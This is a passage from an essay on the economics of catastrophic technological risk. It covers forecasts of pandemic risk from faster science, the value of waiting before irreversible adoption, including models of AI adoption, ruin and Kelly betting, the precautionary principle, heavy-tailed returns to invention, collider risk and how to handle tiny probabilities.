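Clancy takes his estimates of the danger from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people forecast catastrophes up to 2100. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were specialists. They forecast alone, then debated within their own group and with the other group, and could revise their forecasts at each stage. The first row of the table gives their median final forecasts, which Clancy converted into the yearly risks in the other rows.

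| | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Added yearly chance of dying in the time of perils | 0.0021% | 0.0385% | 18 |
| Yearly chance of human extinction from such a pathogen | 0.00016% | 0.0229% | about 140 |

The two groups roughly agree on how likely a large engineered pandemic is, but they disagree widely about how bad the worst one could be. The experts expect a much heavier tail. Extinction makes up about 59% of the added mortality in their forecasts, compared with about 8% in the superforecasters'.

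The experts' estimate of added mortality is a quarter of 0.15%, and the superforecasters' is less than a seventieth of it. If extinction mattered only because of the people it killed at the time, faster science would do more good than harm under both groups' forecasts.

Extinction would also prevent everything that might have come later. Clancy measures the value of this long-run future in years of the present world's total welfare. In his preferred version of the model, faster science is worth the risk if the long-run future is worth less than about 19,000 such years using the superforecasters' numbers, or 95 using the experts'. With the simpler health model, the thresholds are about 91,000 and 472.

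One way to value the future is to assume a constant population and income growth of 1% a year, and then to discount later welfare by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. Applying Clancy's formula to several discount rates gives these verdicts on faster science, with the thresholds of 19,000 and 95:

| Discount rate per year | Value of the future, in years of present welfare | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
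|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62 | worth it | worth it |
| 1.1% | 132 | worth it | not worth it |
| 0.2% | 1,750 | worth it | not worth it |
| 0.05% | 22,000 | not worth it | not worth it |

The 1.1% discount rate is the lowest that US government guidance from 2023 recommends for the very long run, and an earlier Open Philanthropy study of research used 0.2%. Both are ordinary choices, and between them the verdict depends entirely on which forecasters are right. As with the dismal theorem, the answer depends on quantities that nobody can measure well.

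Some readers of Clancy's earlier summary objected to fixed discount rates. At 1% a year, a civilisation 10,000 years from now counts for about one part in 10^44 of a present one, which implies that people in the Stone Age should have accepted our non-existence for a slightly better meal. Others replied that discounting reflects ignorance about the distant future, and that nobody in the Stone Age faced such a choice. This reply is reasonable for most policies, whose effects become harder to trace over time, but weaker for extinction, which we can be fairly sure is permanent. One commenter suggested a discount rate that falls over time, which would give the future more weight and count against faster science.

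### Clancy's verdict

Clancy concludes that faster science is very probably good. He thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts. If the experts are right, he sees an even chance that the dangerous discoveries have already happened, in which case slowing science would no longer help. If those discoveries haven't happened, he sees an even chance that faster science would reduce the risk of extinction by producing defences sooner, citing how very quickly medical research responded to AIDS and Covid-19. This leaves a chance of 25% × 50% × 50%, or about 6%, that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

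He gives three reasons for trusting the superforecasters:

- Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers expected less danger. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at this put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%.
- People who worried most about AI also gave much higher odds of natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, 0.14% compared with 0.01%, which suggests general pessimism.
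- In an earlier study, experts forecast biological attacks for 2013 to 2022. Their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks and their low estimates to 1.23. There was apparently one.

The last reason is weak, as Clancy more or less admits. If attacks are independent and 2.75 is the true average, there is a 24% chance of seeing one or none. The first two reasons are better evidence that some experts are too gloomy, but neither directly tests a forecast of extinction. Only 14 biosecurity experts took part, so a few of them could have moved the group's median a long way.

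A 94% chance that faster science is good is also a share of good cases, so it doesn't measure the size of the harms in the other 6%. Clancy acknowledges that large enough losses in those cases could make faster science harmful on balance, but he doesn't calculate this because he distrusts models that reach so far beyond experience. By a rough calculation, if the ordinary benefits are about equal in every case, a 6% chance of facing the experts' extinction risk raises the threshold from 95 years of present welfare to about 1,500. Faster science is then worth it at a discount rate of 1.1%, but narrowly fails at 0.2%. Counting the cases in which faster science helps to prevent extinction would raise the threshold further, perhaps by enough to make faster science worth it at 0.2% too.

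Clancy's practical advice depends less on the calculation. He recommends using separate policies to speed up science and to reduce the risks from new technology, much as a government can cut taxes to encourage growth while subsidising clean energy. This is sensible where separate policies exist, and the dispute over pandemic experiments suggests that they sometimes do. He makes an exception for fields where the danger is unusually plain, and names gain-of-function research, the usual term for experiments like Fouchier's. When the US pause began, officials had identified only about 18 projects funded by the National Institutes of Health that it might cover, so stopping all of them would have sacrificed very little of the overall benefit of science.

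## Irreversible adoption, waiting and ruin

A choice is irreversible if people cannot undo it without unacceptable harm or expense once they know more. When the US government stopped funding experiments on potential pandemic viruses in 2014, it could resume the funding later, but nobody can recall a virus that has escaped and begun to spread. Most of the calculations so far have compared using a technology with never using it. But people can often wait, and what they learn in the meantime can make waiting the better choice even when adopting at once has a positive expected value.

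### What waiting is worth

Suppose a new technology brings a benefit of 10 in its first period of use. In the second period it brings another 10 with probability 0.9, or does 120 of damage with probability 0.1. Between the two periods, researchers find out which it will be.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 120 | 7 |
| Wait, and adopt only if it is harmless | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
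| Adopt now, and stop if it is harmful | 10 + 0.9 × 10 | 19 |

Irreversible adoption turns out well nine times in ten and has a positive expected value, yet waiting is better. People expect 9 from a harmless second period whether they adopt now or wait, so the choice depends only on whether the first period's benefit exceeds the expected damage of 12. Here that benefit is 10. If it were 15, adopting at once would be worth 12 and waiting would still be worth 9.

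Two 1974 papers introduced this kind of reasoning, one by the French economist Claude Henry and the other, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Arrow and Fisher. Economists call the gain from learning while waiting the quasi-option value. It is the value of waiting when new information will arrive, minus the value of waiting when none will. In the example, people who wait and learn nothing face an expected loss of 3 in the second period, so they never adopt and end up with 0. The quasi-option value is therefore 9.

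*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) turns this into a rule that people should adopt now only if the ordinary net value, here 7, exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of adopting later without learning anything, here 0. The net gain from waiting is 2. Books on investment often call this net gain, rather than the quasi-option value, the option value, which causes a lot of confusion.

The quasi-option value is never negative, because people can ignore information they don't need. But the net gain from waiting can be negative. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) accuse an earlier critic of confusing the two, and quote Arrow and Fisher's caution that an irreversible action can still be worth taking.

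Waiting is also worth less if the research is unreliable. If it would expose a harmful technology only 80% of the time, waiting is worth 6.6, and adopting at once is better. The research has to expose at least five in six harmful technologies for waiting to be the better choice. Impatience also makes waiting worth less, and people who value the second period at less than five-sixths of the first should adopt at once.

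### Adopting one sector at a time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster but may be dangerous. If it is dangerous, a disaster will strike at a random date, after which every sector still using it suffers damage each year. Some sectors will be unable to switch back to the old technology.

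People start with a probability p that the technology is dangerous, and p falls with every year that passes without a disaster. In slightly simplified notation, a sector should adopt when

Q_N − Q_O > p × k × s × [Q_O/(r − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N/(r − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the yearly outputs of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. If the new technology is dangerous, k is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, and s is the chance that the sector is then stuck. D is the yearly damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, and r is the discount rate.

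The left side is the extra output from switching this year. On the right, p × k is the current yearly risk of a disaster, and the square brackets contain what a stuck sector loses, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. Under the model's assumption that D is at least 1, every sector that can switch back after a disaster does so.

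In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, D ranges from 1 to 5 across sectors and half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck. The initial probability of danger is 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. The old technology grows by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. After 20 quiet years, the probability of danger is 8.4%, and after 40 it is 3.3%. Their formula gives these shares of sectors that should have adopted:

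| Years without a disaster | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

After the early years, the technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, for two reasons. First, damage grows with the technology's power. Each unit of yearly net damage in a stuck sector has a present value of 71 units at 2.6% growth and 500 units at 3.8%. Second, with fast growth most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years forfeits only a small part of them.

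This result is fragile because the growth rate of 3.8% is very close to the discount rate of 4%. At a discount rate of 5%, the order reverses, and the same formula has the faster technology reaching every sector after about 32 years and the slower one after about 36. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that faster growth can justify faster adoption if the new technology remains worth using in some sectors after a disaster. They acknowledge huge uncertainty about the parameter values.

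Their conclusion about private firms depends less on these numbers. A firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt too early. The wrong sectors may also adopt first, as when disinformation harms a democracy but earns money for a social media company. A separate tax for each sector would correct both problems, but the government would need to know the damage in every sector. A cruder rule bars the most dangerous sectors from adopting until a set date and leaves the rest free. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, if firms in every sector bear less than the full damage, some rule of this kind does better than no regulation.

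### When only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people in the two-period example could learn the truth only by using the technology, waiting would be worth 0, so they should adopt at once and take the 7.

Fisher and Hanemann accept this point but ask how much use learning requires. If a trial with 1% of users were enough, the best plan would be to run the trial and keep everyone else waiting. That plan is worth 0.01 × 7 + 0.99 × 9, or 8.98. They also doubt that learning usually requires use. An oil company has to drill to find out whether a field holds oil, but biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down.

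Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, thinks that when a technology interacts with human behaviour, people often have to use it to discover its harms. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once millions use it. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm rises in proportion to the share of people who adopt in the first period. The table compares the best rate of adoption with what it would be if people could never learn about harms. An optimist here is someone who would adopt even without learning.

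| | People can stop later | People cannot stop later |
|---|---|---|
| Only use reveals harm | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| Research reveals harm without use | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists don't change |

For example, suppose a technology brings 10 in each period if it is safe and costs 100 in each period if it is harmful, which has a probability of 0.1. The expected value is −1 per period, so a pessimist who could never learn would never adopt. If use reveals the harm and people can then stop, adopting is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10, or 8. If they cannot stop, full adoption is worth −2, but letting 45% of people adopt first and expanding only if no harm appears is worth about 1. (A slip in Gans's printed formula makes the best rate 40%.)

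Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and can never scale it back down. Use and the passage of time both produce information, and the firm may learn more than the regulator. The firm also wants to scale up faster than is best for society, because other people bear part of the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains.

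They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a ceiling on the technology's scale that can rise over time. The regulator sets the ceiling by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. For instance, it might allow 10,000 users in the first year and a million in the second if nothing alarming has happened. Below the ceiling, the firm can do as it likes and pays nothing.

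Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the firm knows and however strongly it favours speed. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, society can do no better than the regulator's own plan. If the firm knows more and stays below the ceiling, it has found a reason to hold back, and because it cares less about the harm than society does, that reason is good enough for society too. They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, this is the only policy that both gives this guarantee and would never later be one the regulator wanted to replace.

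The guarantee holds even if the regulator is ignorant about the firm, but the regulator still has to start with a sensible probability that the technology is dangerous and know how much damage a dangerous technology would do at each scale. People don't know these things when harms are heavy-tailed. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments now seems premature, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm, but three years without a disaster is weak evidence about one that might come once in fifty years.

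### Irreversible rules and the limits of learning

Restrictions can be irreversible too. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that a power company cannot recover the cost of a filter if the pollution later turns out to be harmless. This is a reason to delay requiring filters, but lasting damage from the pollution is a reason to require them sooner.

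In Pindyck's simplest model, the social cost of a pollutant moves up and down at random, and the government can pay a sunk cost once to end all emissions. He shows that the government should wait until the social cost is higher than the level at which ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends acting. If the social cost has no trend and the discount rate is 4%, the required level is double the ordinary one when the social cost varies by about 20% a year, and about 42% higher when it varies by 10%.

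Uncertainty favours delay here because the government can postpone the rule but never repeal it. A temporary pause on a technology is different because the harm it does stops when it ends. But a pause can become permanent if engineers find other work and factories close. If waiting one period meant losing the technology permanently, waiting would be worth nothing in the two-period example, and adopting at once would still be worth 7.

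The prospect of learning can also favour more exposure now, even when no rule has a sunk cost. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) consider people who use a possibly toxic product in two periods. The damage depends on total use, and scientists learn more about the product's toxicity between the periods. Larry Epstein found a general condition in 1980 for whether better information reduces early use, but it is hard to apply to harm that accumulates like this.

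Gollier and colleagues identify two opposing effects. People who expect better information can afford to use more now, because they will cut back if the news is bad. But they also expect to take larger risks later, when the news is good, and a careful person prepares for those risks by using less now. The second effect wins only if

prudence > 2 × absolute risk aversion

For a utility function v, absolute risk aversion is −v″/v′ and prudence is −v‴/v″. Prudence measures how much a person saves in response to a riskier future. For the utility function in the section on catastrophe, these are η/C and (η + 1)/C, so the condition holds only when η is below 1. At the usual η of 2 or 3, expecting better science is a reason to use more of the suspect product now.

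This is consistent with the two-period example, where people were risk-neutral and had to adopt fully or not at all, but it means that "we will know more later" is not a general argument for caution. Gollier and Treich conclude in a chapter on precaution that economics gives weak support for keeping more options open when there is more uncertainty, because other effects can outweigh the benefit of doing so.

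### Ruin over many rounds

People can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. Ruin is a loss, such as a gambler's bankruptcy or the extinction of a species, after which nobody can collect the benefits of later uses. Even a small risk of ruin accumulates over repeated rounds. If each round carries an independent 0.1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is only about 37%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 is about one in 22,000.

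An average over many cases can hide the risk of ruin. Suppose a gambler's wealth grows by 1% in each round, but each round also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything. After 1,000 rounds, the average wealth of a large group of gamblers is about 7,700 times what they started with, but 63% of them have nothing and the others have about 21,000 times their original wealth. A fund that backs thousands of gamblers and pools their winnings can rely on the average. A gambler playing alone can't, and nor can a civilisation, since it has nobody to pool with.

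An expected-value calculation is still valid if it covers the whole future rather than one round. For example, one technology might bring benefits of 10 a year with a 0.1% yearly chance of ruin, and another might bring 1 a year with a 0.001% chance. In any single year the first looks ten times as good. But the expected total before ruin is about 10,000 for the first and 100,000 for the second, because the second lasts much longer on average. With a discount rate of 5%, the totals are about 196 and 20, and the first is better again. How much ruin matters therefore depends on how much people value the distant future.

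In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, asked what fraction of their money gamblers should stake on each of a long series of favourable bets. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a bet on heads either doubles the stake or loses it.

| Share of wealth staked each time | Average gain per bet | Typical long-run growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | +2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
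| 100% | 20% | Ruin at the first tails |

Staking everything on each bet gives the highest average wealth, but only 0.6% of gamblers who do so have any money left after ten bets. Staking 40% also raises average wealth, but the typical gambler slowly loses money, because a 40% gain followed by a 40% loss leaves less than before. Kelly's rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. For bets at these odds, that means staking a fraction equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is 20%. Even a coin that wins 99.9% of the time justifies staking only 99.8%.

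By this argument, a society should never expose everything it has to the same technological risk, however often things go well. It could keep some regions, power grids or seed stocks independent of a new technology, as a gambler keeps some money back.

The economist Paul Samuelson objected that Kelly's rule reflects only one preference among many. Maximising expected log wealth amounts to setting η at 1, and people who care more or less about risk have no reason to adopt that value. The objection is correct, but it does little to defend staking everything, since anyone with an η of 1 or more would refuse to do so in these bets. A more serious problem is that the rule can't rank the available choices if they all carry some risk of ruin. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so expected log wealth is minus infinity for every choice.

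### Precaution and the risks of forbidding

The precautionary principle entered international agreements in the 1980s and 1990s. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration is mild because it does not prohibit any activity. It states only that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a much stronger version. They argue that if an action might severely harm health or the environment worldwide, people should not take it without near-certainty that it is safe, and its supporters must supply the evidence. They apply this rule only to heavy-tailed harms that can spread through the whole system, and leave everything else to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They accept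 small amounts of nuclear power, because the damage from a reactor accident stays fairly local, but reject genetically modified crops, because these can breed with wild plants and farmers plant the same few varieties over huge areas.

Part of their argument is that a person who accepts one small risk of ruin has the same reason to accept the next, and with enough repetitions ruin is almost certain. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable". But this follows only if the risk doesn't shrink. If a 0.1% risk falls by 1% with each round, because people learn or defences improve, the chance of ever being ruined is only about 10%. If it halves each round, the chance is about 0.2%.

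They also argue that ruin lasts forever and is therefore infinitely bad, so no finite benefit can outweigh any chance of it. As with the dismal theorem, an infinite loss leaves no way to choose between two options that both carry some risk of ruin.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long raised a related objection, that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including regulation. Banning nuclear power can mean burning more coal, and patients who need a new drug can die while it is held back for more testing. Sunstein argues that people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. For instance, they may fear a new chemical while assuming that natural substances are safe.

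Taleb and colleagues reply that their version of the precautionary principle doesn't cause paralysis, because it covers so few choices. It doesn't apply to crossing a road, for example, because that risks one life and an accident wouldn't spread to everyone else. They say they trust natural processes because of their record, not because they assume nature is benign. Living things have gone through countless small variations over three billion years without ending life on Earth, whereas a newly engineered organism has no such record. Weitzman used the same history to reach the opposite conclusion about modified crops, since so many mutations have already been through natural selection. The two sides disagree about whether moving a gene between distant species resembles the changes that have already occurred in nature, which is a question for biologists.

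Narrowing the principle answers Sunstein's objection for roads and most medicines, and he has supported special precautions against catastrophe. It doesn't help when the alternative could also be ruinous. Taleb and colleagues partly address this by preferring to remove a source of danger rather than add a new remedy, since remedies have unforeseen side effects. They dismiss the argument that modified crops could prevent famine, comparing it to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. But the comparison works only if the crops carry a real risk of ruin and poverty does not.

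Suppose a society faces a 0.5% chance of ruin this century from natural pandemics. A new vaccine technology would cut that to 0.2% but add a 0.1% chance of ruin through accidents. A rule against every new risk of ruin would forbid the technology and leave the society with a 0.5% chance instead of 0.3%. Choosing the option with the lowest total chance of ruin avoids both this mistake and Sunstein's objection. But it requires estimating very small probabilities, which Taleb and colleagues hoped their principle would make unnecessary.

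## Rare benefits, tiny probabilities and unreliable estimates

Most of the examples so far set a small, steady benefit against a rare and very large harm. But benefits can also be rare and very large, which is the basis of an objection:

1. A few uses of a technology can bring most of its benefits, just as a few can do most of its harm.
2. Anyone who counts large harms that have not happened yet should also count large benefits that have not happened yet.
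3. Therefore a heavy tail of harm is no reason to think worse of a technology.

Both premises are true, and research on inventions supports the first.

### Returns to invention

Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight data sets on inventions by companies and universities. In each set, the top 10% of inventions captured between 48% and 93% of the returns. They conclude that nobody should condemn a research programme because many of its projects fail, since a few big successes matter most. They add that luck doesn't average out even across a large number of projects.

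Gambardella (2023), in *Private and social functions of patents*, describes Scherer and Harhoff's survey of 772 German patents that their owners filed in 1977 and kept in force until they expired in 1995. Scherer and Harhoff asked the owners for the lowest price they would have accepted for each patent in 1980, had they known the profits that would follow. Five patents, each worth more than 50 million marks, accounted for 54% of the total value.

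That figure depends heavily on how much more than 50 million marks the five were worth. To estimate the average patent's value, Gambardella assumes 75 million each, but at that value the five would make up only about 11% of the total. To make up 54%, they would have to be worth several hundred million each. The largest successes are as important to this calculation, and as hard to estimate, as the largest accidents are when calculating the cost of nuclear power.

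Most patents are worth far less than these, whose owners thought them worth 18 years of fees. A lognormal curve fitted to answers from a later survey of 8,217 European patents has a mean of about €3 million, a median of about €400,000 and a most common value of about €6,000. On that curve, the most valuable 1% of patents hold about 38% of the total value. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* quotes similar older estimates. The top tenth of patents held 69% of the value in France, 56% in Britain and 47% in Germany, while the bottom half held between 2% and 7%.

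Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, argue that the tail is heavier than a lognormal curve allows. They estimate a tail index of around 0.7 for financial returns, the same as the estimate for data breaches, so the average return may not settle on any value. (When they measured patents by how often later ones cite them, the index was between 3 and 5.)

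The share of good uses is an equally poor guide when benefits are rare. Suppose 999 of every thousand uses waste $1 each and the other brings a $5,000 benefit. Only 0.1% of uses are good, yet every thousand uses produce a net benefit of $4,001. The objection is therefore right that a technology can be well worth having even if most of its uses are worthless, but rare benefits are as strong a reason as rare harms not to judge a technology by its share of good uses.

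### When rare benefits offset rare harms

The objection's conclusion follows only if the benefits in the tail are large and likely enough to make up for the harms. Two distributions with the same tail index can have very different averages if their upper limits differ. Suppose benefits and harms both follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index (α) of 0.7 and a minimum of $1 million. If benefits are capped at $1 billion and harms at $100 billion, the average benefit is about $24 million and the average harm about $103 million.

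The utility function from the section on catastrophe gives a reason to expect benefits to have the lower limit, at least when they consist of extra consumption. With an η of 2, making a person infinitely rich raises utility from −1 to 0, while halving the same person's consumption lowers it from −1 to −2. No increase in consumption, however large, could then make up for an equal chance of halving it.

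This limit does not apply to every benefit. The benefit of a vaccine that prevents a ruinous pandemic is as large as the harm the pandemic would have done. Societies also tend to copy successes and abandon failures, so millions of people can use a good invention for decades, while a company can withdraw a dangerous toy within weeks. For most products, this makes the tail of benefits longer than the tail of harms. This pattern does not hold when the harm is irreversible, because withdrawing the product comes too late.

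If people postpone an invention by five years, they normally lose only five years of its benefits, and somebody may reach the same result by another route. Ruin, by contrast, permanently ends the benefits of every technology. But a delay can be irreversible for individuals, since a patient who dies before a drug arrives never benefits from it.

### Kent on collider risk

The physicist Adrian Kent considered this objection in a dispute about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven. Some people feared that its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against this possibility convincing. Two groups also derived upper limits on the risk from the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions, yet the Moon still exists and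 stars are not turning into strange matter at any noticeable rate.

One group's main upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe that would kill everyone was two in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) multiplied this by a world population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious limit, one in 100,000, gives 60,000. Kent argues that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so these limits were not reassuring enough by themselves. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths is the ordinary way to calculate expected harm, although the leader of a panel at the European laboratory CERN called it "absurd".

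The group that calculated the lower limit also wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. If each of the 50 million ten-year runs in that period carried a two-in-100-million risk of destroying the Earth, the chance of it happening at some point would be 63%.

Kent stresses that these are upper limits, not estimates, and that the true risk is zero if current theory is correct. He asks whether we would still go ahead if the risk were as high as the limit, which is a sensible way to decide whether the limit alone is enough reassurance. But 120 is the most deaths we could expect under that limit, so comparing it directly with estimated deaths from another technology would be biased against the collider.

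Kent calls it a "partially fair criticism" that his figures leave out the benefits. The collider would advance basic science and had some chance of leading to a discovery that saved many lives. He replies that people would refuse to accept 120 certain deaths even for those benefits. He also points out that benefits might justify a risk but cannot make it negligible, and the public had been told that the risk was negligible.

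To take an invented example, a one-in-a-million chance of a discovery that saves 120 million lives would match the 120 expected deaths. If the discovery would save those lives evenly over a century, spending five years on safety research first would lose six expected lives. If the risk were at the limit, research that removed more than a twentieth of it would justify the delay. Kent thought that more theory and some cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the limits a great deal.

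### When tiny chances dominate

Kent went on to ask what limit would be consistent with other safety rules. British policy on nuclear waste capped the risk of killing about five people at one in a million per year. Applying the same standard of expected deaths to the whole population gives a limit of about 10^(−15) a year. If future generations count equally, the limit falls to about 10^(−22), because Kent roughly estimates that destroying the Earth would mean the loss of 10^17 lives.

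Probabilities this small raise a second objection. If every possible harm is weighted by its probability times its size, then a large enough imagined harm outweighs any real benefit, however improbable the harm is. Anyone could block any technology by describing a terrible enough disaster. Philosophers often call this result fanaticism and treat it as a sign that something is wrong with the reasoning.

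Accepting tiny chances of enormous benefits is surprisingly hard to avoid. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 exchanges, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

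They prove that every theory of how to value such gambles must have one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless: it gives up any certain good, however great, for a tiny enough chance of something vastly better.
- It is timid: it sometimes refuses a slightly lower probability however much larger the prize becomes.
- It is non-transitive: it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

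If a theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the prize makes up for each small drop in probability. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket, which has a tiny chance of an enormous prize, must be better than the first, which has a much higher chance of a smaller one. This is recklessness. By the same proof, if a theory is reckless about harm, many years of certain suffering are better than an arbitrarily small chance of suffering for sufficiently longer.

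Ordinary expected value is reckless only if value has no limit. When harm is measured in deaths among people now alive, the limit is about eight billion, so 1,000 certain deaths are worse than any chance of killing everyone that is smaller than one in eight million. Counting Kent's 10^17 future lives lowers that threshold to one in 100 trillion, but not to zero. The objection is therefore weak against someone who counts deaths in reactor accidents or pandemics, and much stronger against someone who gives weight to futures of unlimited size. Kent left out settlement of other planets, and even a small chance of that would lower the threshold again.

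One could instead say that beyond some point extra harm hardly matters. Beckstead and Thomas think this is especially implausible for harms, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad. It also makes the theory what they call timid, and they illustrate the problem with a machine that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Engineers change it to save 10,000, except that in one out of every hundred cases where it would have worked, it saves only 999. They repeat the change, each time multiplying the usual number saved by ten and reducing the number saved in the bad case by one. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. Every change was plainly an improvement, but a timid theory can imply that the final machine is no better than the original.

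Timid theories can also make a decision here depend on how many people live in a galaxy we can't affect, because those lives determine how close the world already is to the limit. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson uses an argument of this kind to defend fanaticism, which he thinks is less bad than the alternatives.

Recklessness also has serious problems. According to Beckstead and Thomas, reckless theories conflict with some very plausible principles of dominance, roughly that an option is better if it is sure to turn out better. They also rank any chance of an infinite reward above any finite reward. And a person who merely suspects that recklessness is correct may have to act recklessly if they handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility.

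### Ignoring small probabilities

One proposed solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of it. Beckstead and Thomas call the usual formulation "fatally flawed" because its results depend on how finely one divides the outcomes. For example, listing reactor accidents separately by minute and wind direction could split a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident into a million chances of one in a billion. Treating every probability below one in a million as zero would then remove the risk of an accident altogether from the calculation.

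They suggest an improved version that adds up probabilities from the worst and best ends of the distribution. It ignores the outcomes at each end whose combined probability is below a threshold, except to break ties. This solves the problem of fine division, but they consider the resulting timidity especially extreme.

When harms are heavy-tailed, ignoring outcomes below even a tiny probability threshold can matter. In a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.1, leaving out the worst trillionth of harms removes 8% of the average harm, but with an α of 1.5 it removes 0.01%.

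A threshold for ignoring small risks also has to specify whether it applies to each act or to many acts together. At the death rate for American cars, a ten-mile drive carries a risk of death of about one in 14 million. Somebody who ignored risks below one in a million on each trip would never wear a seat belt, although 20,000 such trips carry a risk of about one in 700. Somebody who applied the same rule to each use of a technology would ignore a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, even if people used the technology billions of times.

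The threshold should therefore apply to a whole policy or a lifetime of use. But the same problem then arises across policies, because a society could adopt a million of them that each carry a risk just under one in a million. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to find a view that dismisses efforts to protect the far future without also dismissing seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. Petra Kosonen, whose argument appears in *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, accepts that ignoring small probabilities protects people from "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands a wallet in return for an enormous but very improbable reward. But she denies that ignoring them gives us a reason to stop caring about the far future.

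Another proposal is to accept a new risk if it is smaller than a natural one we already live with. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and under the resulting "asteroid test", artificial risks of extinction are acceptable if they are below about one in a billion per year. Kent reports that many thoughtful people find this reasonable, but he does not. Everybody now alive will die within about 120 years anyway, but nobody would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year on the grounds that this barely changed the total number of deaths. The test would also allow a million different risks, each slightly smaller than the asteroid's.

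None of these proposals affects most of the harms in the earlier sections, because the estimated chances of a costly nuclear accident or a pandemic from a laboratory are well above one in a million a year. People insure their houses against risks of a similar size without being considered fanatical.

A risk of one in a trillion is different because nobody can measure it. The number comes from an argument that could be wrong. Suppose a physicist calculates a risk of one in a trillion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation is mistaken and the risk is really one in a million. The total risk is then about one in a billion, a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from guesses about how likely a mistake is and how high the risk would be if there were one.

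Some such figures have no calculation behind them. In an interview published in 1959, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the risk of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Kent could find no calculation to support this. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, thought Compton had made the number up and that it was far too high.

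The symmetry between benefits and harms is most useful in these speculative cases. If the only evidence for a disaster is that someone can imagine it, someone else can usually imagine an equally improbable benefit from the same experiment, and we have no reason to give either more weight. Once there is evidence for a particular mechanism, such as a virus that has already spread between ferrets, the two no longer cancel out.

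### Estimates too unreliable for policy

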